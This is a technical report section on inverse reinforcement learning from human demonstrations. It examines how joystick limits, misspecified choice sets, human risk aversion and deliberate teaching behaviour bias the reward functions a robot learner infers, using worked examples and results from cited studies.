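The limits also depend on the shape of the movement. In *Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (2026), twenty operators moved a disc over a surface with a joystick and with a touchscreen. On a rectangular area, coverage was about the same, at 98% with the joystick and 99% with the touchscreen. On a wavy path, the joystick covered 84% and the touchscreen 91%. The median time was 5.4 minutes with the joystick and 2.5 with the touchscreen. The joystick's larger coverage error is systematic because it appears on curves and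 not on straight lines.

*How Should We Teach Robots?* (Vanc, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of demonstrating to a real robot arm: pushing it by hand, steering it with a gamepad's thumbsticks, and steering it with hand gestures in front of a sensor. Eight people gave 168 demonstrations, and the robot replayed each one several times. The table shows how often the replays succeeded and how long the average demonstration took.

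| Task | Pushed by hand | Joystick | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a peg | 88%, 17 s | 99%, 26 s | 93%, 38 s |
| Touch a point with a probe | 83%, 20 s | 80%, 39 s | 72%, 42 s |
| Wrap a cable | 58%, 24 s | 53%, 65 s | 49%, 75 s |

The joystick was the most reliable way to teach the peg task, which mostly needs a straight reach downwards. Its disadvantage grew when people had to turn the gripper, because they had to split the motion into separate shifts and rotations and remember which button did what. A single β_D for the joystick would therefore be too low for the peg task and too high for tasks that involve turning the gripper. The volunteers who steered an arm by keyboard for DemPref also had trouble.

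The gaps are larger for a robot hand with fingers. In *DexDirect*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten people a fixed time for each of five tasks. The participants produced 481 successful demonstrations when they moved the arm directly by a handle, 151 when the arm followed a smartphone, and 28 when it followed a camera's view of their hand. The camera system's lag made quick key presses so difficult that the robot often typed the same letter several times. A reward learner that took this behavior literally would infer that the person wanted the letter repeated. Researchers can discard failures like this one, but the slow and roundabout successes remain in the data.

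Guiding the arm by hand can also produce a misleading demonstration, even when the person does nothing wrong. In *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025), one practised demonstrator gave 100 demonstrations of each of three tasks by hand guidance, with a virtual-reality controller and with a spacemouse, a joystick-like device for six directions of movement. Hand guidance gave the most consistent actions and the best programs trained by imitation for opening a drawer and turning over a glass, but it did worst at pressing the top of a hand-sanitizer bottle. The recording contained the arm's positions but not the force of the push, so replaying it did not press hard enough, and correcting for this made the recorded actions jerky.

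### A path the joystick cannot make

A controller's limits bias reward learning through the choice set, which is the set of paths summed over in the noisy-optimal formula. If that set includes paths the controller can't produce, the learner treats them as paths the person rejected.

Suppose someone wants a robot to carry a cup low over a table, and to carry it smoothly. Their joystick can't make a smooth path, so they demonstrate a jerky low one. The learner considers two reward functions. On reward 1 smoothness matters, and on reward 2 it doesn't. These are the probabilities at β_D = 1:

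| Path | Reward 1 | Probability | Reward 2 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth and low | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Jerky and low | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.42 |
| High | 0 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 |

Each jerky demonstration is about 1.7 times as likely under reward 2. After five, the odds are 15 to 1 that the person doesn't care about smoothness, when in fact they do. If we remove the smooth path from the choice set, since the person never had that option, the jerky path has probability 0.73 under both reward functions, and the odds stay at 1 to 1 however many demonstrations the person gives. This is correct, because demonstrations made with this joystick carry no information about smoothness.

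The error grows with β_D, the person's assumed competence, because a higher value makes their failure to take the impossible path count as stronger evidence about the reward. With that path still in the choice set, five demonstrations give odds of only 1.5 to 1 at β_D = 0.2, but more than two billion to one at β_D = 5.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, introduced this problem as a subject of its own and classified the ways a choice set can be wrong. They found that some kinds of error neither help nor harm on average. An extra path could be harmless if every candidate reward function gives it a very low score, because it then adds almost nothing to any of the sums. The smooth path is harmful because one candidate gives it a high score and the other scores it neither high nor low.

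### Assuming less of the demonstrator

No learner will have an exact model of what a particular person can do with a particular joystick. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) ask whether it is better to overestimate or underestimate the person's abilities. In their example, a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee can't avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. If the learner compares the demonstration with every possible trajectory, most of the alternatives spill less, so for any β above zero it infers that the person wants coffee spilled.

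The proof covers an extreme case, in which the person always picks the best trajectory available to them and no two trajectories earn the same reward. The learner then keeps only the reward functions that make the demonstration the best option in the choice set. If the learner's choice set is too large, it may contain a trajectory that beats the demonstration under the correct reward function, and the learner then permanently rules out the correct one. This can't happen if the set is too small, because the best trajectory in the full set is also the best in any smaller part of it that includes that trajectory. At worst, the set contains only the demonstration, so every reward function fits equally well and the learner learns nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend underestimating the choice set, because learning nothing is better than becoming certain of the wrong reward function.

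Waiting for a person to reveal their limits would take too long, because people trying to teach a task avoid showing their worst. Suppose a person can either tilt the cup or flip it over. At β_D = 5, with rewards scaled from 0 to 1, the chance of seeing at least one flip in fifty demonstrations is at most 29%.

The method therefore builds a choice set out of the demonstrations themselves. For each demonstration, it generates alternatives that the person could probably have managed:

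- the same path with small random deformations, as if the person's hand had slipped
- a similar path that needs fewer commands
- a similar path on which the commands change less, as if the person had held the joystick steady

The learner then applies the ordinary noisy-optimal formula but sums over only the demonstrations and these alternatives. If the alternatives spill more coffee than the demonstration did, the learner infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

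If the cup-carrying example still excludes the impossible smooth path but adds an even jerkier low path that scores 0 on reward 1 and 1 on reward 2, five jerky demonstrations favour reward 1 by nearly 5 to 1. The learner correctly infers that the person wants a smoother path than any they demonstrated.

It would reach the same conclusion about a person with a perfect joystick who made jerky paths because they didn't mind them. The proof doesn't cover this person, because they value smooth and jerky paths equally and the proof rules out ties. Using a small choice set like this therefore builds in the assumption that the demonstration was the person's best effort, which is a good assumption for someone struggling with a joystick but a poor one for someone in a hurry.

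Jonnavittula and Losey tested the method on four simulated tasks. In one, the simulated person could see only a short distance. Two others limited how often the person could change their input, and the last let them steer only one of three cars at a time. The method used these limited demonstrations to recover what the simulated people wanted, whereas a learner that assumed any trajectory was possible became overconfident.

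Ten students then used a two-axis joystick to steer a seven-joint robot arm, giving three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks. The method estimated the reward weights more accurately than the learner with the full choice set, and the resulting behaviour lost less reward. It also outperformed a learner that used only the random deformations, so adding the simpler alternatives helped. The participants preferred the behaviour it learned (p < 0.01).

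The demonstrators were real people, but some of their limits were artificial. In the marker-stacking task, the researchers added noise to the robot's motion. In the coffee-carrying task, they linked the arm's movement to its rotation so that the cup tilted whenever it crossed the table. The method was designed for limits like these. The study doesn't show how the method performs with an ordinary joystick, where some of the jerkiness may come from carelessness. The method also has settings that need tuning, possibly for each environment.

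Li, Jain and colleagues later took a different approach to the same problem. Their learner ignores the demonstrated actions and rewards the robot for getting closer to the goal, counting states that came later in a demonstration as closer. When the robot finds its own way between two states that the learner is confident about, the learner fills in values for the states along the way, so shortcuts earn reward. In a small grid where the demonstrator could move only along rows and columns, this was the only method that found the diagonal. On a real arm with the one-axis joystick, this method took 12 seconds to pick up an object, while a program that copied the demonstrations took 100.

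The speed comes from assuming that the person cares about reaching the goal and not about the route. A person might take a path around the edge of the room because the joystick can't move diagonally or because they want to protect a rug, and the two demonstrations could look the same. A learner built to find shortcuts would presumably drive over the rug.

### Do the rankings hold with real people?

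A method that performs best on simulated demonstrations may not perform best on human ones. The door and hammer tasks provided early evidence of this, and the design choices whose rankings changed suggest why. Orsini and colleagues studied adversarial imitation, in which a discriminator network learns to tell the demonstrator's behaviour from the program's, and the program earns reward when the discriminator mistakes its behaviour for the demonstrator's.

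The discriminator gives each piece of behaviour a probability D that it came from the demonstrator. The best reward was ln D − ln(1 − D) with machine demonstrations and −ln(1 − D) with human ones. In theory, the first reward penalises the program without limit for entering a state the demonstrator never visited, whereas the penalty from the second is bounded. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the bound helps because a program may be unable to match a human exactly.

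Smaller discriminators that learned more slowly also worked better on human data, and regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its data too closely, helped more. Spectral normalisation, the best regulariser on most tasks, did worse than another regulariser on both human tasks. These results suggest that the discriminator was learning the operators' quirks.

More recent evidence is milder. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) compared methods for imitating imperfect demonstrators, using data from twenty people and from simulated people with three kinds of random error. The paper's own method assumes that the person meant an action close to the recorded one, and searches for the simplest behaviour that fits. It did best with the real people and with two of the three kinds of simulated error. In the third, the simulated person usually acts perfectly but occasionally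 makes a random mistake. A rival method that copies the most common action sometimes did better in this case, because this person's most common action is the correct one.

Simulation led to the right choice of method most of the time, and to the wrong one where the errors were easiest to write down. This wasn't apparent from the scores. In one task the real demonstrations earned 12.3 on average and the simulated ones 13.1, but Sagheb and Losey point out that similar scores don't mean similar errors. They also found that the learner did worse than plain copying when it allowed the intended action to be too far from the recorded one.

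### Which way the learned reward moves

Most of these limits make demonstrations slower, jerkier and more roundabout than the person intended, so a learner that models the person as able to do better gives too little weight to speed, smoothness and directness. It is less likely to be wrong about which outcomes the person wants, since people usually reach the goal. But a joystick makes straight lines easy, so a learner may give them too much weight. The controller in the simulated eye also shortened the typical path by about a fifth, which would make the person seem to care more about short paths than they did.

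The same mistake gives the demonstrations too much weight relative to the preferences. A person comparing two videos isn't limited by the joystick, so they can be asked directly whether they prefer the smooth path or the jerky one. At β_P = 1, they would have to choose the smooth path eight times in a row to outweigh the five jerky demonstrations. A person who answers as the noisy-optimal model predicts would sometimes choose the jerky path, so it would take about 25 answers on average.

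Calibrating β_D is a poor remedy here because the fitted value for the same person and joystick depends on the task the researcher picks. When asked to demonstrate reward 1, the person produces the jerky path every time. With the smooth path still in the choice set, the best-fitting β_D is 0, which treats the person as choosing at random, because any higher value makes the jerky path less likely. For reward 2, the jerky path is one of the two best, so the fit keeps improving as β_D increases without limit, and the person looks perfect.

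A learner that used β_D = 0 would also discard the demonstrations' evidence that the person prefers a low path to a high one. Correcting the choice set keeps this evidence. With the smooth path removed and β_D = 1, the five demonstrations favour reward 1 by 148 to 1 over a reward function that scores the high path 1 and the low path 0. The learner then relies on the preferences for evidence about smoothness.

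## Caution when outcomes are uncertain

Even with a perfect controller, a person may demonstrate a safe action instead of one with a higher expected reward. This caution can bias demonstrations as systematically as a bad joystick does, but the person may also want the robot to copy it.

### A hundred dollars for certain

People who choose between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130 tend to take the $100, although the gamble pays $104 on average. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, use this choice to show a limit of the noisy-optimal model. If each dollar is one unit of reward, the model gives

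$$P(\text{gamble}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-4\beta)}$$

The 4 is the gamble's advantage in expected dollars. The model predicts that the person takes the gamble 98% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.1, and 50% at β = 0. It can't predict a preference for the sure sum unless β is negative, and a negative β would also mean that the person prefers $100 to $130 when both are certain. If 70 people in 100 take the $100, the best-fitting non-negative β is therefore 0, as it was for the person whose joystick couldn't make a smooth path.

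### Cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed cumulative prospect theory, under which a person can prefer the sure sum. The theory replaces both the outcomes and the probabilities in an expected value with distorted versions.

People in this model judge an outcome x as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as what they have now:

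$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{\alpha} & x \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & x < 0 \end{cases}$$

An α below 1 means each additional dollar matters less than the one before. A λ above 1 means losses count for more than equal gains, which is called loss aversion. The median estimates from 25 graduate students were α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25. The median student found a coin flip with a possible loss of $100 acceptable only if the possible gain was at least $202.

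The model also replaces each probability p with a weight:

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma})^{1/\gamma}}$$

The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With these values, the curve raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, so an 80% chance of a gain counts as 61%, and a 5% chance of a loss counts as 11%. When there are several possible gains or losses, the model ranks them and applies the curve to cumulative probabilities.

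The sure $100 is now worth 100^0.88, or about 57.5, and the gamble is worth 0.61 × 130^0.88, or about 44. If we put these values into the noisy-optimal formula in place of the dollars, the sure sum becomes the more likely choice at every β above zero. Almost all of the reversal comes from the probability curve. Without it, the gamble would be worth 0.8 × 130^0.88, or about 58.0, still slightly more than the sure sum.

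The theory predicts caution in some choices and risk-seeking in others. Tversky and Kahneman found that the students avoided risk in 88% of choices about likely gains and 80% of choices about unlikely losses. But they sought risk in 78% of choices about unlikely gains, as people do when they buy lottery tickets, and in 87% of choices about likely losses. A hazard near a robot is usually an unlikely loss, so the prediction of caution matters most for demonstrations.

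Two things complicate measuring a demonstrator's caution and correcting for it. The curve fits well only for probabilities between about 5% and 95%. Many collisions are less likely than 5%, and people may either greatly overweight such rare events or ignore them. The students also showed no general trait of risk aversion, so a test with money gambles may not predict how careful someone will be with a robot arm.

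### A wide detour around a drop

Suppose a robot has to pass an unfenced drop. The direct route runs along the edge and has a 5% chance of a fall, which carries a penalty of 30. A detour avoids the edge but takes longer, for a penalty of 2. The learner has two candidate reward functions. Reward A, the correct one, contains only these penalties. Reward B adds a penalty of 3 for being close to the edge, whether or not the robot falls.

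| Route | Expected reward under A | Expected reward under B | Value to a cautious person with reward A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −1.5 | −4.5 | −5.0 |
| Detour | −2 | −2 | −4.1 |

The last column uses the 1992 parameters. Under reward A, a person with these parameters takes the detour even though the edge route is better on average. A risk-neutral learner assumes that people care only about the average, so it can't attribute the detour to caution. At β_D = 1, it gives the detour a probability of 0.38 under A and 0.92 under B, so five detours favour B over A by 88 to 1.

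The mistake does little harm at the same drop, where the robot copies the detour, but it does harm when the robot reaches a similar edge behind a railing. No fall is possible there, so the direct route is clearly better under A. Under B, the direct route still has a penalty of 3, compared with 2 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour unnecessarily.

If the learner has no feature for closeness, it may instead conclude that the penalty for a fall is 60 rather than 30, which five detours favour over A by 27 to 1. A robot with that penalty behaves sensibly at the railing but gives up too much reward when a fall is likely. It would give up 50 to prevent a certain fall that the person would rather accept. The researcher's choice of features therefore determines which situations the inflated penalty affects.

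### Yellow lights and unstable towers

Kwon and colleagues tested whether people's caution is strong enough to matter for a robot. They asked 30 people online to imagine driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would cost $500, while stopping would make them late and bring a smaller penalty. The light turned red either 95% of the time, which made stopping the better choice, or 5% of the time, which made accelerating better.

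The researchers also varied what the drivers knew. In some questions they gave no probability of a red light, in some they stated it, and in others they described what had happened to earlier cars, such as 19 of the 380 that accelerated getting a red light. People answered each question once with an eight-second limit and once without.

Most people stopped in every condition, even when the light would rarely turn red and stopping was the worse choice on average. A later version of the paper, *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2021), shows that between 55% and 80% of people stopped in each of the eight conditions that gave drivers some information about the odds. In other questions, where one option was much better, people chose it 93% of the time. Caution seems to change the choice mainly when the expected rewards are close.

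The second task was to stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21 points. Stanford AI Lab reports that 84% of the 50 people in an online survey preferred the stable tower. Ten more people built towers with the real arm, after ten practice rounds that showed them how often each kind fell. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials.

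In those trials, a robot that assumed noisy-optimal partners reached for the cup needed for the unstable tower and got in people's way. A robot using prospect theory predicted that people would build the stable tower. It finished sooner and moved a shorter distance (p < 0.05 for both).

These results are convincing evidence that people lean towards the safe option, but weaker evidence that prospect theory explains why. With the 1992 parameters, the unstable tower is worth 15.7 and the stable one 14.0, so the theory would have wrongly predicted that people prefer the unstable tower. The robot's model succeeded because its parameters were fitted to people's choices. With only two options, a model with several free parameters can match almost any split, while the noisy-optimal model can't predict that people will choose the worse option more than half the time. The small p-values for the models'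 accuracy seem to come from comparing 30 random draws of the parameters, not 30 people, so they don't show how well the result would generalise.

A maze game provides a better test because Kwon and colleagues fitted each model on one maze and evaluated it on another. Seventeen people played, and the prospect-theory model predicted their paths better (p < 0.05). In the second maze, 12 of the 17 gave up a certain reward of 2 for a 5% chance of 25, which is worth only 1.25 on average. But 15 of the 17 chose a safe path worth about 0.9 over one that usually gave 1.6 but had a 5% chance of losing 8.4, so at least ten people did both. The 1992 parameters predict this combination, which no single setting for a person's level of caution would.

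### Learning the attitude to risk

A learner that doesn't account for a person's attitude to risk can mistake their caution for part of their reward function. One remedy is risk-sensitive inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates the reward function and the attitude to risk together. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) did this with models from behavioural economics, and demonstrated it on a gridworld and on a model of ride-sharing passengers responding to price changes.

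Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, avoid committing to one formula for caution. They assume that the person has a set 𝒫 of probability distributions in mind and judges each action by the worst of them. For an uncertain cost Z, the person acts to minimise

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_q[Z]$$

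This is the ordinary expected cost if 𝒫 contains only the true probabilities, but if 𝒫 contains every possible distribution, the person plans for the worst case. At the drop, someone who thinks the chance of a fall could be anywhere from 5% to 10% would treat the edge route as having a cost of 3, and would take the detour even if their reward included no penalty for being close to the edge. The learner fits the shape of 𝒫 along with the reward weights.

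Ten people tested the method in a driving simulator, where they had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. The car began a new manoeuvre every 1.5 seconds. One minute of driving was used for training and another for testing. The method predicted the distance between the cars better than a risk-neutral learner did for all ten people, by 2.6% to 22% and by about 11% on average. The gains were largest for cautious drivers. One of them stayed about six car lengths back, and the method inferred that this driver put the chance of sudden braking at between 50% and 85%, when it was really 30%.

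Singh and colleagues report the weights that both learners inferred for two drivers in the same experiment, which allows a small test of the inflated closeness penalty. For a driver who often braked pre-emptively, the risk-neutral learner put 0.19 of the total weight on not getting too close, compared with 0.07 for the risk-sensitive learner. It also put much less weight on keeping up with the other car (0.23 compared with 0.64). This is the pattern expected from the detour example. For the driver who stayed six lengths back, however, the risk-neutral learner put less weight on not getting too close than the risk-sensitive learner did (0.05 compared with 0.09).

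One possible reason is that the penalty applied only within 2.5 metres, and this driver rarely came near that distance, so the demonstrations barely constrained the penalty's weight. Nobody knows either driver's true weights. The direction of the bias is clear in a two-route example, but it can evidently change when several features could explain the same caution.

Caution can also affect which actions people say they prefer. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), simulated people compared actions for a robot moving among pedestrians, and each action had 50 possible outcomes. When the simulated people followed prospect theory, a learner that fitted the theory's parameters chose much better actions than a risk-neutral learner, whose regret stayed higher as the data grew. But when the simulated people cared only about the average outcome,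 the risk-neutral learner did better, because the other learner's extra parameters made its learning less efficient. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested this with real people.

### People who wanted more caution than they showed

In the examples so far, the demonstrator was more cautious than the average reward justifies. For drivers, the error can be in the opposite direction. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) recorded 15 students in a driving simulator. In a second session, they had the students ride as passengers while the simulated car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. Nobody told the students that one style was their own.

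On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own (p = 0.01). A learner that took their demonstrations literally would have set the penalty for closeness too low, and one that also "corrected" for excessive caution would have ended up even further from what they wanted.

Most students didn't realise they were asking for a style different from their own. They nearly always preferred the style they thought was theirs (the correlation was 0.86), but between 46% and 67% of them, depending on the task, failed to identify their own driving. UC San Diego's *How Much Risk are Humans Willing to Take When Interacting With Robots?* reports a similar gap in an online experiment, where people underestimated how much risk they would take.

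The preference for caution was clear in only two of the four driving tasks. In another, where a slow car ahead forced a lane change, students on average preferred a style slightly less defensive than their own, and one student, not knowing that the driving was theirs, complained about the amount of room the car had left. The overall result also looks more certain than it is, because the statistical test counts several ratings from each of only 15 people. According to Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, respondents in a later survey who trusted self-driving technology wanted a car that matched their own driving.

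Basu and colleagues connect their result to earlier findings that people prefer lower speeds when they aren't in control. If that explains the result, the demonstrations needn't contain any mistake, because a person can want to be driven differently from how they want to drive.

### Error or preference?

Kwon and colleagues call the stable tower suboptimal, which is true if the person wants to maximize their average points. But a reward function need not be proportional to points or dollars. Someone whose satisfaction grows as the 0.8th power of money gets more expected satisfaction from the sure $100 than from the gamble, even without distorting the probabilities. Any power below about 0.85 is enough. Caution then belongs in the reward function, and even a noisy-optimal learner can represent it if its features let reward grow more slowly than money. We can't distinguish this person from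 someone who underweights an 80% chance by observing only one choice.

Some patterns of choice don't fit any reward function over outcomes. Singh and colleagues recount the Ellsberg paradox, in which people bet on the color of a ball drawn from one of two urns. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer the known urn when red wins $10, and they still prefer it when black wins. No value for the $10 explains both choices. The preference isn't necessarily a mistake, since a person may understand the paradox and still dislike unknown odds.

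A more useful criterion is whether people would keep the cautious choice once they had the facts and time to think. Someone who takes the detour because they wrongly believe that half of all robots fall presumably wants the robot to use the correct figure. By contrast, most of the yellow-light drivers still stopped when the survey stated that the light had a 5% chance of turning red and let them take as long as they liked. This suggests that they wanted to stop, at least in a survey where the fines were imaginary.

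Repetition can change the answer too. The demonstrator passes the drop a few times, while the robot may pass it a thousand times. Over a thousand trips, the detours cost 2,000 and the falls about 1,500, and the edge route has roughly a 99% chance of costing less. A person who would sensibly refuse a single gamble might want the robot to take it every day if a fall only means a repair bill, but probably not if the robot could fall on someone.

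### How much weight cautious demonstrations deserve

Comparisons seem a natural way to correct an inflated closeness penalty because, as Tung and colleagues point out, they often show a single definite trajectory for each option. The robot passes safely in nineteen out of every twenty recordings of the edge route, and a person with reward A prefers those recordings to the detour. At β_P = 1, four such answers outweigh the five detours and restore the learner's belief in A.

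When the learner acts on this belief, it maximises expected reward under A and sends the robot along the edge, where it falls once in twenty trips. The person avoided that risk in all five demonstrations. Their answers show how bad a fall is and how tedious a detour is, but not how they weigh a small chance of a fall against a certain detour. If the person wants the robot to be cautious, the demonstrations are the learner's only evidence of it, and lowering β_D discards that evidence. The learner should instead keep the demonstrations, fit the person's attitude to risk, and use it when planning. It could also ask about the risk directly, by showing the person how likely each outcome is on each route.

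If the person regards their caution as a mistake, the learner still needs to model it, but should then plan for the best average outcome. A learner that can't model caution should give the demonstrations less weight only as evidence about closeness, just as it would give them less weight only as evidence about tight turns if the person had used a bad joystick. For drivers like the students in the simulator, it should learn about closeness from the comparisons they make as passengers.

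Calibrating β_D has the same weakness here as with the joystick, because the result depends on the task. People answered correctly 93% of the time when the expected rewards were far apart, so calibrating on those questions would give a high β_D. The learner would then apply that value to questions where the expected rewards were close, and on those most of the same people chose the safer option even when it was worse on average.

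## Demonstrating to teach rather than to perform

People who know that a robot is learning from them may deliberately choose a worse action because it makes their point clearer. *Demonstration and Pantomime in the Evolution of Teaching* reports that human demonstrators typically exaggerate and slow down some actions so that a learner notices what matters. A *literal learner* assumes that the person is only performing the task, so it can mistake slowness for patience, just as it does when the slowness comes from a slow joystick. It can also mistake a deliberate detour for a preference for something along the way.

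### From performer to teacher

In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues build a model of teaching in three steps. They start with a performer, who follows the action-by-action noisy-optimal model and so gives each demonstration ξ a probability P_do(ξ | r). An observer watches the performer and works backwards to the reward function with Bayes' rule:

$$P_{\text{obs}}(r \mid \xi) \propto P_{\text{do}}(\xi \mid r) \, P(r)$$

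This observer is the literal learner. The teacher imagines such an observer and favours demonstrations that would lead it to the right answer:

$$P_{\text{show}}(\xi \mid r) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(r \mid \xi)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\xi'} P_{\text{obs}}(r \mid \xi')^{\alpha}}$$

The parameter α plays the same role in teaching as β does in performing. At α = 0 the teacher picks demonstrations at random, and as α grows the teacher picks the most informative one more and more often. Someone teaching "even numbers" would rather give 2, 18 and 202 than 2, 2 and 2, even though random draws from the even numbers are equally likely to produce either list.

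In this version the teacher doesn't care what the demonstration costs. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, gave the teacher both motives. At each step, the teacher earns the ordinary reward plus a bonus for any increase in the observer's belief b in the true reward function:

$$r_{\text{show}} = r + \kappa \, (b_{t+1} - b_t)$$

A larger κ means the demonstrator cares more about teaching. Ignoring discounting, the bonuses over a whole demonstration sum to the observer's total gain in belief, so repeating a loop adds to the total only if each lap persuades the observer further.

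A learner can also assume that the demonstrator is teaching, and apply Bayes' rule to a teacher's probabilities instead of a performer's. Papers call such a learner "pragmatic" or "pedagogic", but this report uses the plainer term *teaching-aware*.

### Keeping to the pavement

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, use a small example to compare the two learners. A person can reach a goal over grass or along a pavement, and both routes are equally good if walking on the grass is allowed. A robot knows the pavement is allowed but doesn't know whether the grass is. It watches the person take the pavement.

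| Probability of taking the pavement | If grass is fine | If grass is off limits |
|---|---|---|
| Performer | 1/2 | 1 |
| Ideal teacher | 0 | 1 |

A literal learner that starts with even odds now gives 2 to 1 odds that the grass is off limits. A teaching-aware learner is certain, because a teacher who didn't mind the grass would have walked on it to make that clear.

The certainty depends on the teacher being perfect. If the grass is fine to walk on, walking over it makes the observer sure that it is, while walking along the pavement leaves the observer's belief that it is at 1/3. By the formula above, a teacher with parameter α takes the pavement in this case with probability 1/(1 + 3^α). A learner that knows α and sees the teacher take the pavement should give odds of 1 + 3^α to 1 that the grass is off limits, which is 4 to 1 at α = 1 and 10 to 1 at α = 2.

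The same demonstration therefore carries different weight depending on what the learner assumes. Suppose the person was in fact performing, doesn't mind the grass, and later says that they prefer the grass route to the pavement. If walking on forbidden grass lowers the reward by 2, this answer favours "grass is fine" by about 4 to 1 at β_P = 1. That's enough to reverse the literal learner's conclusion. A learner that assumed a teacher with α = 2 would still conclude that the grass was off limits, and one that assumed an ideal teacher could never reverse its conclusion, however many such answers it got.

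### What people do when asked to show

Ho and colleagues tested their model on people recruited online. In one experiment, 59 people moved around a small grid with three possible goals. All 59 knew which goal was correct on each round. One group earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group earned a bonus based on the performance of a partner who would see their moves but didn't know the goal.

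Some routes reveal the goal sooner than others. If the goal is up and to the right, a person who goes right first seems for a while to be heading for the goal at the lower right. People in the showing group took the more informative route on an average of 1.82 trials out of 3, compared with 1.05 in the performing group (p < 0.001), even though reaching the goal would have revealed it to their partner anyway. They also swerved more on the way to the lower-right goal, where the model predicts no difference between the groups.

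In another experiment, 58 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colours (orange, purple and cyan) was either safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points), which gives eight possible reward functions. All participants knew which colours were safe, and they were paid for the points they earned. The researchers told half of them that another person would watch their moves and then play on a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to the participant's own bonus.

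The performers took efficient routes. The people who were showing visited the various safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and looped back and forth where two safe colours met. On average they revisited squares 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the performers. Both groups earned about the same number of points, because neither safe tiles nor extra steps lost points. The experiment therefore shows how people teach when teaching doesn't lower their score. On a real robot, visiting the various safe options takes time and effort, so people would probably do less of it.

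Ho and colleagues then gave both sets of demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which assumes that demonstrators are performing. It recovered the tile values more accurately from the people who were showing, so a literal learner can benefit from teaching without recognising it. However, the researchers had not allowed the algorithm to assign a positive value to any tile except the goal. Without this restriction, it might have assigned a positive value to orange tiles because of the loops.

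Teachers will also take risks to show a learner something. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) built a game with green tiles that sometimes carried the player two squares instead of one. This happened three times out of four on rounds when the tiles were "strong" and one time out of four when they were "weak". Players lost 10 points for landing on a red tile. People who had to show a partner whether the green tiles were strong made about 0.7 more jumps per round than performers, and more of their jumps risked landing on red.

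A partner who sees a risky jump infers that the player expects it to work. A literal learner that already knew the odds would instead conclude that red tiles don't matter much. Caution causes the opposite error, so a learner can't correct for both by assuming that people exaggerate dangers.

### Informative demonstrations that look like bad ones

Ho and colleagues also fitted the performer model to each group, separately for each of the eight reward functions. They report the noise as λ, the inverse of β_D. Converted, the fitted values are:

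| Safe colours | β_D, performing | β_D, showing |
|---|---|---|
| Orange, purple and cyan | 50 | 12.5 |
| Orange and purple | 50 | 10 |
| Purple and cyan | 50 | 3.3 |
| Purple only | 25 | 11 |
| Each of the other four cases | 50 | 50 |

People who were showing look noisier than people who were performing in exactly the half of cases where purple was safe, presumably because the layout of the grid made visiting the purple tiles look like a detour. The extra noise isn't carelessness, because the teaching model fitted the showing group better than the performer model did, even with no limit on how much randomness the performer model could assume. *Communication in Action* reached the same conclusion by fitting a later version of the model to each person.

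Ho and colleagues don't discuss how to weight demonstrations against preferences, but their table suggests that a learner that trusts demonstrations according to how close to optimal they look may discount the most informative ones. This would do little damage in the tile game itself. Even at β_D = 3.3, a performer would be nearly 800 times as likely to step on a safe tile as on an equally convenient dangerous one, so a single step is strong evidence. The problem becomes serious when rewards are closer together and teaching means giving up some reward.

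Suppose that a detour over some purple tiles wastes time worth 0.5, and that the tiles cost a further 2 if they are dangerous. With β_D = 1, the performer model gives:

| Route | Reward if purple is safe | Probability | Reward if purple is dangerous | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.92 |
| Over the purple tiles | −0.5 | 0.38 | −2.5 | 0.08 |

The detour favours "purple is safe" by 5 to 1, while the direct route favours "purple is dangerous" by only 1.5 to 1. Measured in log-odds, the detour provides four times as much evidence as the direct route, even though it earns less reward. If purple is safe, a teacher with α = 2 takes the detour about 81% of the time.

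Suppose a researcher calibrates β_D by asking this teacher to demonstrate a task on which everyone knows that purple is safe. The teacher mostly takes the worse route, so the best-fitting non-negative β_D is 0. The learner then ignores the teacher's demonstrations and relies entirely on the teacher's preferences. Calibration failed in the same way for the person whose joystick couldn't make a smooth path and for the people who preferred a guaranteed $100. A filter that removes low-scoring demonstrations would also discard the detours.

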